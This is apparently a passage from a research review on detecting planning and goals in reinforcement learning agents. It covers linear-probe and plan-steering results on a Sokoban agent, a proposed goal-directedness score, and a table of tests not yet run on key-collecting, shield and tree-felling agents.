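Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans inside an agent that had no built-in planner. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent had a memory and performed three rounds of internal computation before each move.

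Bush and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input. For each square, one kind of probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether a box would leave it and which way. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. These probes did far better than probes given only the picture of the board, so the network had apparently worked out much of its future route.

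The predicted routes also changed as the agent computed. Some grew forward from boxes and others backward from targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps, its plans improved.

Bush and colleagues altered these plans to check that they affected behaviour. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added patterns to the network's activity that marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent or a box towards the long one. They tested 200 levels of each type and counted a success when the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random patterns of similar size.

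| What the researchers redirected | Layer of the network | Success with learned patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The agent | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| A box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Changing the Sokoban agent's plans usually changed what it did in the expected way, which is strong evidence that it used them. This result makes it harder to dismiss planning in the key collector just because its designers built no planner. But the key collector has no memory, and mistakes do far less harm in its mazes than in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a type of network that normally has no memory, though they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

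Planning is compatible with any goal. In the key game, researchers could use probes to predict which keys the agent will pick up and which chests it will open. If the agent planned to collect a key and then open a chest, that would suggest the key was a means. If its plans repeatedly ended at useless keys, the network might be planning towards keys as an end, or a simple rule might be choosing a key and leaving the network to find the route. Researchers could tell these explanations apart more easily if they could find and alter what determines the agent's choice of destination.

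No published study seems to have looked for such plans in an agent trained on Heist, the game from which the key maze was adapted, although one may exist. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) trained agents on Heist and raised PPO's score from 29.6 to 71.0, but a higher score does not establish whether an agent plans. Heist would suit a further test because each key opens only the lock of its own colour. Researchers could add a second blue key and see whether the agent still plans to fetch it after opening the blue lock.

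### Scoring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a score for how well a supposed goal predicts an agent's choices. For each average level of success at the goal, the method finds the most random policy that reaches that level. The score is the accuracy of whichever of these policies best predicts the agent's choices, minus the accuracy of guessing at random.

Suppose an agent at a junction goes to a key 90% of the time and to a chest 10% of the time. The most random policy with that success rate makes the same choices, so the score for the goal "reach keys" is

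0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.37

An agent that chose keys and chests equally often would score zero, and one that always chose the key would score 0.69. But the agent that goes to keys 90% of the time scores 0.37 for the goal "reach chests" as well as for "reach keys", because avoiding chests makes its choices just as predictable. The paper acknowledges that one might prefer a negative score here. Researchers would therefore have to check whether the agent was seeking chests or avoiding them.

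This score depends on behaviour, like the earlier check that compares goals with fixed rules. A reflex that always took the agent to a key would get the highest possible score in this example. The score could help compare "collect keys" with "open chests" as descriptions of a trained agent, but it could not determine whether keys were an end for the agent.

### Tests still to run

Published work on the three agents includes few of these tests:

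| Test | Key collector | Shield agent | Tree agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome devaluation | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Choices at increasing distances | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Comparison with simple programs | Not reported | Random movement only | Random and greedy policies |
| Retraining speed | Not reported | Not reported | Recovery reported, but not how many last trees the agent felled first |
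| Critic's value estimates | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Probes or changes to internal plans | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Goal-directedness score | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The shield experiment is most similar to the test without chests, because its agents kept playing after the last monster died. The tree agent needs different tests, since cutting down a tree earns reward directly. Reading the critic would probably be the easiest test for the key collector, because the 2022 code is public. Outcome devaluation would require a new version of the game and agents trained to understand its markers.
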